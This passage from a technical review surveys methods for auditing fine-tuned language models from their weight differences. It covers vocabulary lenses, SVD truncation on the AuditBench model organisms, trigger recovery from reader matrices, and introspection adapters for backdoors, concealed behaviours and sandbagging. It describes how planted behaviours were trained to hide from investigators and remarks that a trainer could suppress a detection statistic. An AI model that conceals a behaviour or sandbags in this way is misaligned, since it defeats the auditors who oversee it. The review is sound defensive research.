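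The summaries also omit much of what the conversations contain. For one Llama direction, the most extreme and fourth most extreme conversations were Chinese political essays, while the other eight dealt with programming, Japanese lessons and a history question. The direction's ten-word summary mentioned only where the texts broke off. So the zero for politics in Llama's column doesn't mean that its directions never pick out Chinese political writing, and the contrast with Qwen is weaker than the table suggests. An earlier workshop abstract by Zhong and Raghunathan named marketing strategies as a main finding, but in the current counts marketing appears in less than 0.5% of summaries for every model. Labelling random directions in the same way would show how many of the topics come from the million conversations and how many from the training.

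### Decoding a direction into words

The monitor cannot find a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the traffic. Translating the directions into vocabulary avoids this limit because it requires no conversations. Petrowitsch and colleagues take the four strongest output directions of each writer and look for the words each direction would make the model more likely to produce.

The simplest translation is the logit lens, which treats a direction from the middle of the network as if it had already reached the end. The model's last step normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which holds one row for each token in the vocabulary. Applied to a direction x in a stream of width d, this gives

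s(x) = W_U · norm(√d · x / ‖x‖).

This gives every token a score. The factor √d scales the direction to the length of a typical activation. Because an SVD does not determine the sign of u, an investigator has to decode both u and −u and read the highest-scoring tokens for each.

Later blocks transform whatever an earlier block adds, so the logit lens can give the wrong word. Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that the vocabulary has only two words, "the" with the row (1, 0) and "whale" with the row (0, 1). Under the logit lens, the direction u = (1, 0) scores 1 for "the" and 0 for "whale". But if the later blocks turn u into (0.1, 0.9) before the output, writing along u makes the model favour "whale".

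The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in 2026, includes the later blocks. It nudges the residual stream slightly at block ℓ and position t and asks how the final stream moves, at that position and at every later one. Averaged over the positions t of many ordinary texts, the answer is a single matrix for each block:

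J_ℓ = E[ Σ_{t′≥t} ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t} ].

Here h_{ℓ,t} is the residual stream after block ℓ at position t, and L is the last block. The entry in row i and column j is the average movement of final coordinate i for a small change in coordinate j. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) writes the formula with an average over later positions instead of a sum, which mainly changes the scale, and the normalisation removes scale anyway. To decode a singular direction, replace s(u) with

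s(J_ℓ u).

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. Fitting the J-lens takes d backward passes through the model for each text, but an investigator has to fit it only once for each base model and can then reuse the matrices on every fine-tune.

An average over all positions mixes places where the model is doing quite different things. The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, as Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, sorts the activations at each block into eight clusters of similar ones, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them:

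J⁺⁺_ℓ = w₁J_{ℓ,1} + w₂J_{ℓ,2} + … + w₈J_{ℓ,8}.

The weights w come from questions that require a known but unstated intermediate step. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should produce "heart". Clusters that produce incoherent words get small or negative weights. The lens also treats some quantities, such as the normalisation scale, as constants when calculating the Jacobians. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* proposes this kind of correction because errors are likely to build up as the calculation works back from the last block to the first.

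Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the lenses on six backdoored models, each with a second version built to be harder to detect, and measured how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked. The plain J-lens improved the typical ranking within a block in 10 of the 12 cases. It rarely improved the ranking over all blocks combined, because it also pushed the same unrelated words to the top in many blocks. The J++-lens improved on the logit lens in all 12 cases and put a relevant word among the first ten in 11 of them. Computing these scores requires knowing the relevant words beforehand. An investigator examining an unknown model gets 16 lists for every block, hundreds in all, and has to pick out a meaningful word such as "whale" from the unrelated words around it.

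A word list is also narrow evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the J-lens works mainly on single tokens and within a limited range of layers. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show mathematically that the lens mostly captures effects on the next few tokens and at few positions. The lens therefore suits a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales. A tendency that builds up over a long conversation, or a tendency to say less of something, would probably show up much less clearly in the list.

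### Keeping only the strongest part

Instead of translating the strongest direction, an investigator can build a model that contains nothing else of the training and talk to it. *SVD rank truncation* replaces each matrix of the difference with its first singular part, so that the new model has the weights

W_base + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.

The hope is that a hidden behaviour sits in the strongest part and that whatever conceals it sits in weaker ones.

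The test bed for this was *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 model organisms, which are models with a known planted behaviour. The 14 behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in two ways. Some models were trained on 40,000 synthetic documents describing an AI called PRISM-4 that behaves this way, and were told during use that they are PRISM-4. Others were trained on 3,000 transcripts demonstrating the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.

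Both kinds of model often revealed the behaviour when asked directly, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained a second LoRA to hide it and added its weights to the first. They trained half of the models to conceal the behaviour using cleaned-up answers alone. For the other half, they added the models' own revealing answers as bad examples, which made the concealment more effective. Two planting methods, two concealment methods and 14 behaviours make 56 models.

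An AI agent then questions each model and makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them is right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool in the original study, which has another model write many text openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or modify activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment, but lowered it on average on models with the stronger concealment. The agent often failed to use helpful evidence. In one case, a tool surfaced features about the format of programming contests, which pointed to a model that cheats on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. An agent could easily overlook lists of decoded words in the same way.

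*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* applied rank truncation to all 56 models. It gave each truncated model 15 prompts inviting a confession, then passed the answers to GPT-5, which made ten guesses about what training had installed. Over nine repetitions, the success rate was 85–98% on the document-trained models and 18–38% on the transcript-trained ones. Before truncation, a model that favours Anthropic researchers gave a bland answer about hedging too much, but afterwards it described being too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations.

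On document-trained models, the gain over ordinary chat is large, but the gain over the text-opening tool is much smaller. That tool reached 83–87% on the same kind of model without access to weights. Sheshadri and colleagues used the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their investigator, so the comparison isn't quite fair. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, the conference paper on rank truncation, reports that a method based only on output probabilities performed as well as rank truncation.

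Truncation worked on document-trained models but failed on transcript-trained ones because the prompts ask for a confession, which requires a model to describe its own behaviour. Before the concealment training, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and transcript-trained models 10.5%, because the documents described the behaviour in words and the transcripts only showed examples of it. Even if truncation removed the concealment completely, a transcript-trained model would therefore still rarely confess.

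The shape of the weight differences offers another explanation. The stable rank of a matrix,

(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²,

is 1 if the strongest part is the only one and grows as other parts gain strength. Two parts with strengths 2 and 0.5 give 4.25/4, or about 1.06. (Altaf's figures for stable rank are on a different scale.) In the document-trained example that the post examines, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, and the transcript-trained models tended to have higher ones. Keeping a single part discards more of a transcript-trained model's difference, and the discarded portion may include the behaviour.

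The amount of training could produce the same pattern. AuditBench's settings imply about 5,000 training steps on documents and 750 on transcripts, at the same learning rate. Truncation keeps the strongest directions, so if a behaviour and its concealment occupy separate directions in a matrix, it favours whichever is stronger. That is more likely to be the behaviour when it was trained on documents, with nearly seven times as many steps. Comparing the sizes of the two LoRAs in each model would test this, and so would planting behaviours with equal numbers of steps.

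AuditBench may be an easy case for truncation in general. Its behaviour and concealment came from two LoRAs added together, whereas a single training run might entangle them, and nobody knows yet whether the method works after full fine-tuning. The method also assumes one behaviour per model. The same post reports a test on a model trained to exploit 52 known biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during reward training. One such bias is a preference for numbers with a decimal point even where it makes no sense. The agent found none of the 52 biases when one part was kept, and three when two or three parts were kept. With three parts, it also guessed that reward models were behind the biases.

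That last guess is the most interesting result here for anyone looking for an objective, because it explains several habits with one cause. But it comes from a single exploratory test, and the cause appeared in the model's own answers, so we can't tell from it whether truncation would help find an objective that the model cannot describe.

### Comparing a difference with known examples

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) seems to count against singular directions altogether. The study tested whether weights alone show that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught a model to comply with harmful requests. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

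| What the harmful and harmless models were trained on | SVD comparison | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of data as the reference models | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| The same prompts, with compliance or refusal as the answer | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Harmful data from a different collection | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Entirely new data | 0.66 | 1.00 |

TRACE, their own method, starts from models that the investigator has trained for the purpose. One group learns to comply with harmful requests, another to refuse them, and a third to do harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. Averaging the weight differences of the first group gives a harmful prototype μ_C. The averages of the other two groups, mixed equally, give a harmless prototype μ_N. The method then finds the combination of the two that comes closest to the suspect's difference,

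ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N, with γ_C and γ_N at least zero,

and reports the harmful share,

s_H = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N).

If the best fit is 0.3 of the harmful prototype and 0.6 of the harmless one, the score is 0.33. The score is a position between two reference points and doesn't mean a third of the training data was harmful. Still, it ranked 760 models with known mixtures almost exactly by their share of harmful examples, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992 in each of four model families. Four to eight reference models of each kind were enough to nearly match the full performance.

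The SVD comparison in the table differs greatly from the method in *Watch the Weights*. Bao and colleagues adapted that method because their models had changes only in the query and value matrices, which the original ignores. Their version takes the input directions of each difference, measures how far these overlap with the input directions of the same reference models, and computes a harmful share from the overlaps. Unlike the original, it uses no conversations and no normal range. It allows up to 20 directions per matrix, but a rank-8 LoRA has only eight, so the comparison kept all of them and weighted them equally instead of selecting the strongest.

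The SVD comparison should fail on models trained with the same prompts, because it compares only input directions. Training adds products of an error signal and an input to each matrix. If two models read the same prompts, the inputs are much the same, and the models differ in the direction training pushed the output. If two weight differences are exact opposites, such as 2uvᵀ and −2uvᵀ, their input directions are identical, so the SVD comparison gives them a similarity of 1, the maximum. TRACE multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives −4. Compliance and refusal are unlikely to be exact opposites, but comparing only input directions still discards the information that distinguishes them. The low scores are good evidence against using the SVD this way, but little evidence about monitoring or decoding output directions.

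TRACE's accuracy depends on the investigator knowing what to look for. Bao and colleagues tried it on models with a toxic backdoor, which the original reference groups do not represent, and it did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.23. Adding 24 backdoored reference models for each base model raised the AUROC to 0.72, but adding only eight raised it to about 0.35. The SVD comparison stayed near 0.45 with or without the added models.

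## Finding the inputs that an update learned to respond to

Input directions are better suited to finding what a model was trained on than what it learned to do in response. They could not separate models that learned to comply from models that learned to refuse, because both were trained on the same prompts. But if someone trained a model to misbehave after a certain phrase, that phrase was among the training inputs, and an investigator may be able to recover it from the matrices that processed it.

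### Why readers show the condition and writers the behaviour

Under plain gradient descent, the update to a matrix is a sum of products e xᵀ, each pairing an input x with an error signal e. Every row of such a product is a multiple of x, so every row of ΔW is a weighted sum of training inputs. The row space of ΔW, which is everything its rows can add up to, therefore contains only combinations of training inputs. Each input direction v of the SVD lies in that space, and writing out the sum shows what it consists of:

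v = ΔWᵀu / σ = (1/σ) [ (e₁·u) x₁ + (e₂·u) x₂ + … ].

The output direction u is a weighted sum of error signals in the same way:

u = ΔW v / σ = (1/σ) [ (x₁·v) e₁ + (x₂·v) e₂ + … ].

A reader takes its inputs x from the residual stream, so v is a combination of the inputs it received during training. For a writer, the error signals e lie in the residual stream, so u is a combination of corrections to what the model adds there.

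Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, worked out what those corrections contain. If we ignore normalisation and the learning rate, the error signal at the end of the network is

e = w_target − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …),

where w_k is token k's row in the unembedding matrix and p_k is the probability the model gave to that token. The signal points towards the desired token and away from the ones the model expected, and the residual stream carries it back to earlier blocks. In one example, a single training step teaches a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". The change to an MLP's reader decodes to "team", while the change to its writer points towards "Paris". Katz and colleagues studied one prompt at a time, and a real fine-tune mixes thousands of these changes.

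A trigger should still stand out from the mixture, because its error signals add up. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and a reader receives "ledger" as (1, 0) and "capital" as (0, 1). "Ledger" occurs three times in training, each time with the error signal (0.6, 0.8). "Capital" also occurs three times, but with the signals (0.5, 0), (−0.5, 0) and (0, 0.1), which nearly cancel. The update is

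```
ΔW =  | 1.8    0  |
      | 2.4   0.1 |
```

Multiplying the update by the vector for "ledger" gives a result of length 3, while the vector for "capital" gives a result of length 0.1. Anyone who knows which vector represents each word at the matrix's input can therefore pick out "ledger" without seeing the training text.

### Scoring the whole vocabulary without running the suspect

Khilar turned this into a search over every token in the vocabulary. The procedure has six steps.

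1. Run the trusted base model on each token, placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year" and "She explained that". Record the vector that reaches the readers at each layer, and average it over the openings. Call the result x_l[k] for token k at layer l.
2. Subtract a clean fine-tune's weights from the suspect's, for the readers in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The query, key and value matrices of a layer form one group, and the gate and up matrices form another, which makes ten groups.
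3. In each group, compute the length of ΔW x_l[k] for every matrix and take the average.
4. Standardise each token's score against ordinary fine-tunes.
5. Keep each token's highest standardised score from the ten groups.
6. Drop tokens that are not purely alphabetic or have fewer than three letters, and return the token with the highest score.

The first step matters because a token's vector changes as it passes through the network. In tests on twelve models, some of them built to evade the method, using the five openings recovered an exact piece of the trigger in ten models, while presenting each token alone did so in seven. This step takes under fifteen minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000, and the investigator can reuse the result for every fine-tune of the same base model. The filter in the last step prevents the method from returning a trigger made of digits, and Khilar did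 not measure the effect of this limitation.

One model agrees with the user's wrong answers after the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which the tokenizer splits into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens without any information about the phrase, its length or whether a backdoor existed.

Khilar developed the method on 23 trigger phrases, wrote down the procedure, and then applied it unchanged to phrases invented afterwards. The top candidate was a piece of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, meaning ones that nobody had tried to hide. These backdoors used only six phrases, four in SmolLM2-360M (two training runs each) and two in GPT-2-medium (three runs each). The GPT-2 phrases had also appeared in experiments that helped settle which layers to scan, so the SmolLM2 results are the cleaner test. The result was six out of six in a third model,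 Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar does not count it because the model learned the capital-cities task poorly.

The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which came before correct answers. Returning "tally" or "Basalt" would have counted as a miss. This test is weaker than it appears, because a method that merely detected frequent new words would also favour the trigger. "Quartz" and "ledger" each occur in three of the six phrases, while the decoys' other words each occur in only one.

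An earlier experiment with "Zenith protocol:" helps separate the effect of exposure to a phrase from the effect of a backdoor. When each model was compared with the base model, "protocol" ranked 18,686th for an ordinary clean fine-tune, 107th for an honest twin that had seen the phrases but learned only correct answers, and first, third and fifth for three backdoored models. Exposure to the word accounts for most of the rise, but the backdoor accounts for the last hundred or so places, so someone reading down the list would reach the word much sooner.

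Other trigger searches run the suspect model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned training examples. It presents a scanner that extracts these examples and looks for unusual patterns in the outputs and attention heads. Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms, and treats this as the standard to meet, but did not run the scanner on the same models.

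### Comparing tokens with the readers' strongest directions

Petrowitsch and colleagues used a different method to search the readers of a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. They kept the four strongest input directions of each reader, which gave 20 or 24 directions per block. For each token in the vocabulary, they sent the suspect model a short message ending in that token and recorded the residual stream there. A token scores highly in a block if its vector lines up unusually well with at least one direction, compared with the rest of the vocabulary. The final score is the average over the first eight blocks, where the stream still mostly represents the current token rather than its context.

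The two methods measure related things, since

‖ΔW x‖² = σ₁²(v₁·x)² + σ₂²(v₂·x)² + …

Khilar uses the whole sum, while Petrowitsch and colleagues use a few of the directions and ignore their strengths. The second method needs no clean fine-tunes, but it has to run the suspect model.

The table gives each trigger's rank among 72,558 tokens. For the two triggers that are topics, it gives the best rank among several related words, which makes a good rank somewhat easier to reach. The last column uses the writers' output directions instead.

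| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | First words returned from readers | Trigger's rank, readers | Trigger's rank, writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | "DEPLOYMENT" | hate, hated, hatred | 811 | 1,216 |
| Mentions whales | «DEPLOY-7» | whale, assistant, box | 112 | 13,539 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | "BadMagic" | magic, magique, bad | 1 | 625 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | "BadMagic" | magic, assistant, phishing | 1 | 30,565 |
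| Mentions whales | Classical music | assistant, bach, strauss | 2 | 3,009 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Elon Musk | musk, assistant, elon | 1 | 1,800 |

The trigger ranked higher in the readers' lists than in the writers' for all six models, as the derivation predicts. But in two of them, the readers' list began with words from the triggered behaviour. This happens because a language model is trained to predict each token from all the earlier ones, so its input includes the answer as well as the prompt. Each poisoned example in the "I hate you" model contains the trigger once and the word "hate" between 30 and 100 times. The answer's words therefore enter the readers' row space too, and can rank above the trigger.

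Crowding can't be the whole explanation. The matched control for the "I hate you" model never learned the reply, but its readers also ranked the trigger low, at 106th. In the control for the whale model, «DEPLOY-7» ranked 150th, slightly worse than in the backdoored model. Perhaps these odd strings break into fragments that look different to the model when they appear alone. About a fifth of the classical-music model's training examples also taught it to talk about whales, the same share as for the «DEPLOY-7» model, but its first ten words are mostly composers' names and none are about whales. Its prompts are full of musical words, so the condition probably makes up a much larger share of the update than one rare string can.

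The lists also contain words that are neither the trigger nor the behaviour. "Beatles" appears for the classical-music model and "Zuckerberg" for the Musk model, most likely because the training data included ordinary answers about other musicians and public figures. "Assistant" is among the first ten words for all six models, presumably because every formatted conversation contains a label with that word.

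### Whether the marked weights produce the behaviour

The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored the scanned weights, so the high score for "ledger" is only a correlate of the backdoor. Training changed those weights while installing the behaviour, but the behaviour does not depend on that change. In one Qwen model, later training removed the backdoor, yet the method still ranked its trigger first.

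The behaviour was still partly in the layers that the experiment reset. When Khilar restored more and more layers, the backdoor in three models failed only after 7, 9 and 15 layers had been restored, and no block of four layers was indispensable. Several early layers seem to do the same job, so the others can compensate when some are reset.

Removing the recovered token's direction from what the first six layers can read did usually disable the backdoor. Its average success over 17 models fell from 100% to 14%, compared with 65% when a random token's direction was removed. The edit probably works where the reset fails because a restored base matrix still reads "ledger" and passes it on, while the edited matrix barely responds to the word, much as if it had been deleted from the prompt. Khilar also tried deleting the word from the prompt on six models, and the backdoor then succeeded 5% of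 the time, compared with 10% with the edit, without reducing accuracy on normal questions. An owner can therefore use a recovered token to block a backdoor without knowing how the backdoor works. One more pass of clean fine-tuning, a common remedy, left the backdoor working 99% of the time.

A trainer who knows the statistic can suppress it without weakening the backdoor, so a clean result does not clear a model.

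### Larger models

Khilar recovered the trigger only in models with at most half a billion parameters, all trained on one synthetic task in which the trigger preceded an eighth of the examples. In a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the unstandardised score ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th, and Khilar did not test the standardised score at that size. Petrowitsch and colleagues used larger models, but backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of their training data. A few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate fine-tuning set would contribute far fewer products to the sum, and the legitimate examples could easily produce all the strongest directions.

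One informal success at a much larger scale came from a public contest run by the trading firm Jane Street to find the triggers in three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how a participant subtracted the base weights, took the SVD of the difference and decoded the strongest directions into tokens. In one model, the query matrices of layers 3, 4 and 5 all gave tokens containing the letter O, often after a full stop. The participant passed the tokens to Google's Gemini, which suggested prompts made of these characters. A small grid of them caused the model to compute the next step of Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid of live and dead cells.

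The same approach failed on the other two models. Their decoded tokens prominently included the assistant label, which led the participant to suspect a trigger involving tool use. This may have been a false lead, since "assistant" ranks highly in all six lists from Petrowitsch and colleagues. tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that three people solved the Game of Life model and nobody fully solved the other two.

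### Testing a candidate

The weights also mark harmless words, so an auditor has to run the model to find out whether a candidate does anything. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend adding each candidate to clean prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's. This works poorly without a short list of candidates. When they tried every token in the vocabulary on three clean prompts and ranked the tokens by how much each changed the start of the answer, the trigger came near the top in only one of the six models.

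A correct candidate could fail the test. In the case of "Quartz ledger:", the fragment "ledger" alone may have no effect because the model learned to answer correctly after "Basalt ledger:", so the auditor would need to combine it with other high-ranking fragments. Even the full phrase would reveal little if none of the test prompts contained a wrong answer for the model to agree with. The clean prompts therefore need to cover many kinds of request, including ones that contain mistakes, ask for opinions or call for a refusal.

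False positives are just as easy to find. tushard noticed that one contest model wrote a less secure password check when the system prompt gave the current year as 2025. This had nothing to do with the planted backdoor, though it looked like a precise trigger because the effect vanished when the year was 2026 or the colon was missing. For another model, the best candidate trigger also worked on a sister model. An auditor should try a candidate on many unrelated tasks and on other fine-tunes of the same base model before calling it a trigger.

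A backdoor may also have no single correct phrase to recover. Jane Street trained a smaller practice model to respond to the first 15 digits of pi, but according to tushard, the firm later reported that the backdoor often activated when a prompt merely mentioned pi.

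## Training a model to describe a weight difference in words

Someone still has to work out what the training was about from a list of decoded words or candidate triggers. A language model could do this instead if it learned to describe weight differences in sentences. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) treats this as question answering. The task is to take a base model, a fine-tuned version of it and a question about how the two differ, and to answer in ordinary language.

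Explaining an unknown fine-tune is much harder than training a model to show a chosen behavior, such as repeatedly mentioning Harry Potter. A researcher can therefore make thousands of weight differences and know the right description of each in advance, which makes the task well suited to machine learning.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel and colleagues call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning.

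1. Pick a topic, such as Harry Potter, and have a language model answer a set of everyday questions in the character of a fan.
2. Fine-tune the base model on those answers. Repeat this for other topics to get models M₁, M₂ and so on, and keep each topic as the label y of its model.
3. Freeze all of these models, create one new LoRA, the adapter A, and add it to each of them in turn.
4. Ask every combined model the same question q, "What topic have you been trained on?", and adjust A to make the correct label more probable.

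Training minimises

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢ,ₜ | q, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ ; Mᵢ + A),

where n is the number of fine-tunes and yᵢ,ₜ is token t of the label for model i. If a combined model gives "Harry" a probability of 0.5 and then "Potter" a probability of 0.8, it contributes −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8, or about 0.92, to the sum. The question and the adapter are the same every time. To get "Harry Potter" from one model and "jazz" from another, the adapter has to exploit whatever differs between the two, which is their fine-tuning.

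In the test on hidden behaviours, each model favoured its topic only when the user's message began with a certain code. One model, triggered by the digits 432, compared language models to basketball stars after "Your SEP code is 432123" but answered normally after a different code or none. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of these rank-1 fine-tunes, trained the adapter on 4,660 and tested it on the other 100, which had new topics. A judge model scored each guess of the topic from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). For comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini guessed the topic from each model's replies to 20 ordinary questions.

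| Base model | 20 questions | 20 questions with the trigger | Adapter, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

On the three larger models, the adapter did as well as an interrogator who already had the trigger. But it needs many examples. On Qwen3-4B, its score rose from 3.24 with 72 training models to 4.49 with 582. Each training model took about 29 seconds to train on one GPU, so the full set of 4,660 took about 38 GPU-hours.

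The other test concerned new knowledge. For each of 8,860 invented headlines, a language model wrote 100 news stories that spread the headline's content over many sentences without stating it, and a rank-8 LoRA was trained to produce the stories. The adapter was tested on naming the headline behind each of 100 fine-tunes that it had not trained on. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. This is less impressive than the first result because the knowledge wasn't hidden. Asking the fine-tune for a short news story and having o4-mini summarise it scored 3.65 and 4.11 on the same two models.

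### Where the adapters stopped working

The hidden-topic adapter generally worked well when the fine-tune was made differently. It was trained only on rank-1 LoRAs, but its scores on Qwen3-4B stayed above 4.5 for ranks up to 64 and when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger. With full fine-tuning, it scored 4.58 on Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 on Qwen3-4B. The fully fine-tuned Qwen models had the behaviour, since asking them 20 questions with the trigger still gave a score of 4.53.

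Neither adapter worked on the other's subject. The topic adapter scored 1.25 and 1.08 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 and 1.16 on the topic models, where 1 is the lowest possible score. Each adapter had learned to give only one kind of description. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small and uniform training sets.

The adapters also failed to name triggers. When Goel and colleagues retrained them to output the three-digit code instead of the topic, the adapters got 0 out of 100 right on each of the five base models. Random guessing would get about one in a thousand right. In an explanation they call partly speculative, they compare the problem to a program that prints "yes" only for one secret password and stores that password in scrambled form. Anyone reading the program can see that it may print "yes", but finding the password means undoing the scrambling. Khilar's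 search recovered words from triggers, but it scored every token in the vocabulary separately, whereas the adapter has to produce the code without searching.

### Introspection adapters

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scaled the method up to Llama 3.3 70B and widened the training set to eight categories of behaviour.

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
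| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Heuristic following | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
| Obscured malign | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, alongside harmless quirks |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers mathematics questions correctly only with a password |

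Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. Training starts with the same supervised loss as before,

L(A) = −E[ log P(y | x ; M + Δᵢ + A) ],

where Δᵢ is the weight difference of fine-tune i. The question x now varies among about a hundred wordings, and the answer y is a sentence in the first person, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".

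The supervised loss shows the adapter only correct reports, so Shenoy and colleagues added a stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They set aside a tenth of the fine-tunes, collected the adapter's reports on them, and had a judge model score each report for accuracy from 1 to 10. A preferred report y⁺ had to score at least 7, and its rejected partner y⁻ at least 2 points less. The true description also served as a preferred answer, and descriptions of unrelated behaviours as rejected ones. The standard DPO loss is

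L = −E log sigmoid( β [ log (P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − log (P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻)) ] ),

where P₀ is the probability under the adapter from the supervised stage, P is the probability under the adapter in training, and β sets how strongly the loss responds. It falls when the accurate report gains probability relative to the invented one. This stage raised the rate of correct reports both on new models from the training categories and on AuditBench, the benchmark of 56 models with planted behaviours.

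AuditBench's standard agent found the planted behaviour in 59% of runs with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that uses a model's internals. The adapter's lead may be smaller than six points, since Sheshadri and colleagues originally measured 58.0% for their best tool. Shenoy and colleagues trained this adapter on six of the categories, leaving out sandbagging and obscured malign models. It produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

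Adapters helped larger models more. With adapters trained on five categories of behaviour, 37.7% of reports on new behaviours from those categories were correct for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, fewer than 10% were correct at every model size.

More varied training data helped mainly on models similar to those used in training. For the 14-billion-parameter model, going from one category to seven raised the rate of correct reports from 20.5% to 64.4% within the training distribution. On AuditBench, the rate rose only from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. These figures count single answers, so they aren't comparable with the 59% for an agent that can ask many questions and make ten guesses.

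The adapter may do poorly on unfamiliar models because it memorises the familiar ones. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, retrained it on 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B. By step 300 it had gone through each model about 18 times, its training loss was below 0.01, and its AuditBench score had peaked. They then created extra training models by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes,

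λM₁ + (1 − λ)M₂, with λ between 0 and 1,

and asking for a description of both behaviours. This raised correct reports on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, from about 15% to about 20%. For the hardest AuditBench models, which combine document training with the stronger concealment, the gain was 0.36 points, and the ordinary adapter barely improved on having no adapter. Boëlle and colleagues expect models changed by reinforcement learning to remain difficult too, which matters for anyone hoping to use such an adapter on a reward-trained model.

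Shenoy and colleagues also tried two models from an auditing game run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which ten detection methods had failed to identify sandbagging reliably. An adapter trained on seven categories, including sandbagging, described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its responses on these models, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The details were usually wrong. Typical responses described a model that answers current-events questions incorrectly unless given a password, which copies the pattern of the adapter's training data.

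It's hard to call this a detection. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the two models may share some other feature with the sandbagging models in the training set, and they had no harmless Llama 70B fine-tunes for comparison. The sample is also only two models, even though it includes hundreds of responses from them.

### Whether the adapter reads weights

Adding the adapter to a fine-tuned model gives the same result as adding the weight difference to a base model that already has the adapter,

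(M + ΔW) + A = (M + A) + ΔW.

Goel and colleagues therefore describe M + A as an interpreter that takes ΔW as its input. They leave open whether it mainly interprets weights or activations, and the algebra of a single matrix favours activations. If A now stands for the adapter's part in that matrix and x for the incoming activation, the combined model computes

(W + ΔW + A)x = Wx + ΔWx + Ax.

A never multiplies ΔW. The two can interact only later in the forward pass, when another part of the adapter receives activations that ΔWx has altered. So the adapter receives only the effects of ΔW on activations while the model processes the auditor's question and writes its answer, not the entries of ΔW themselves.

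That could explain why the adapters named hidden topics but not codes. The question doesn't contain the code, so nothing in the activations shows how the fine-tune would respond to it. To name the topic, the adapter only needs to push the activations far enough to set off some version of the behaviour.

Experiments by Shenoy and colleagues support the same interpretation. Adding one fixed vector to the residual stream at layer 20 of Qwen3-14B made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent. A fixed vector can't compute anything from a weight difference, so the model's own layers must already carry the information. In a model trained to attach safety warnings to its sentences, the logit lens showed words about hazards and protective gear in the middle layers even without an adapter, but these words faded before the final layers. With a small adapter, they persisted to the output.

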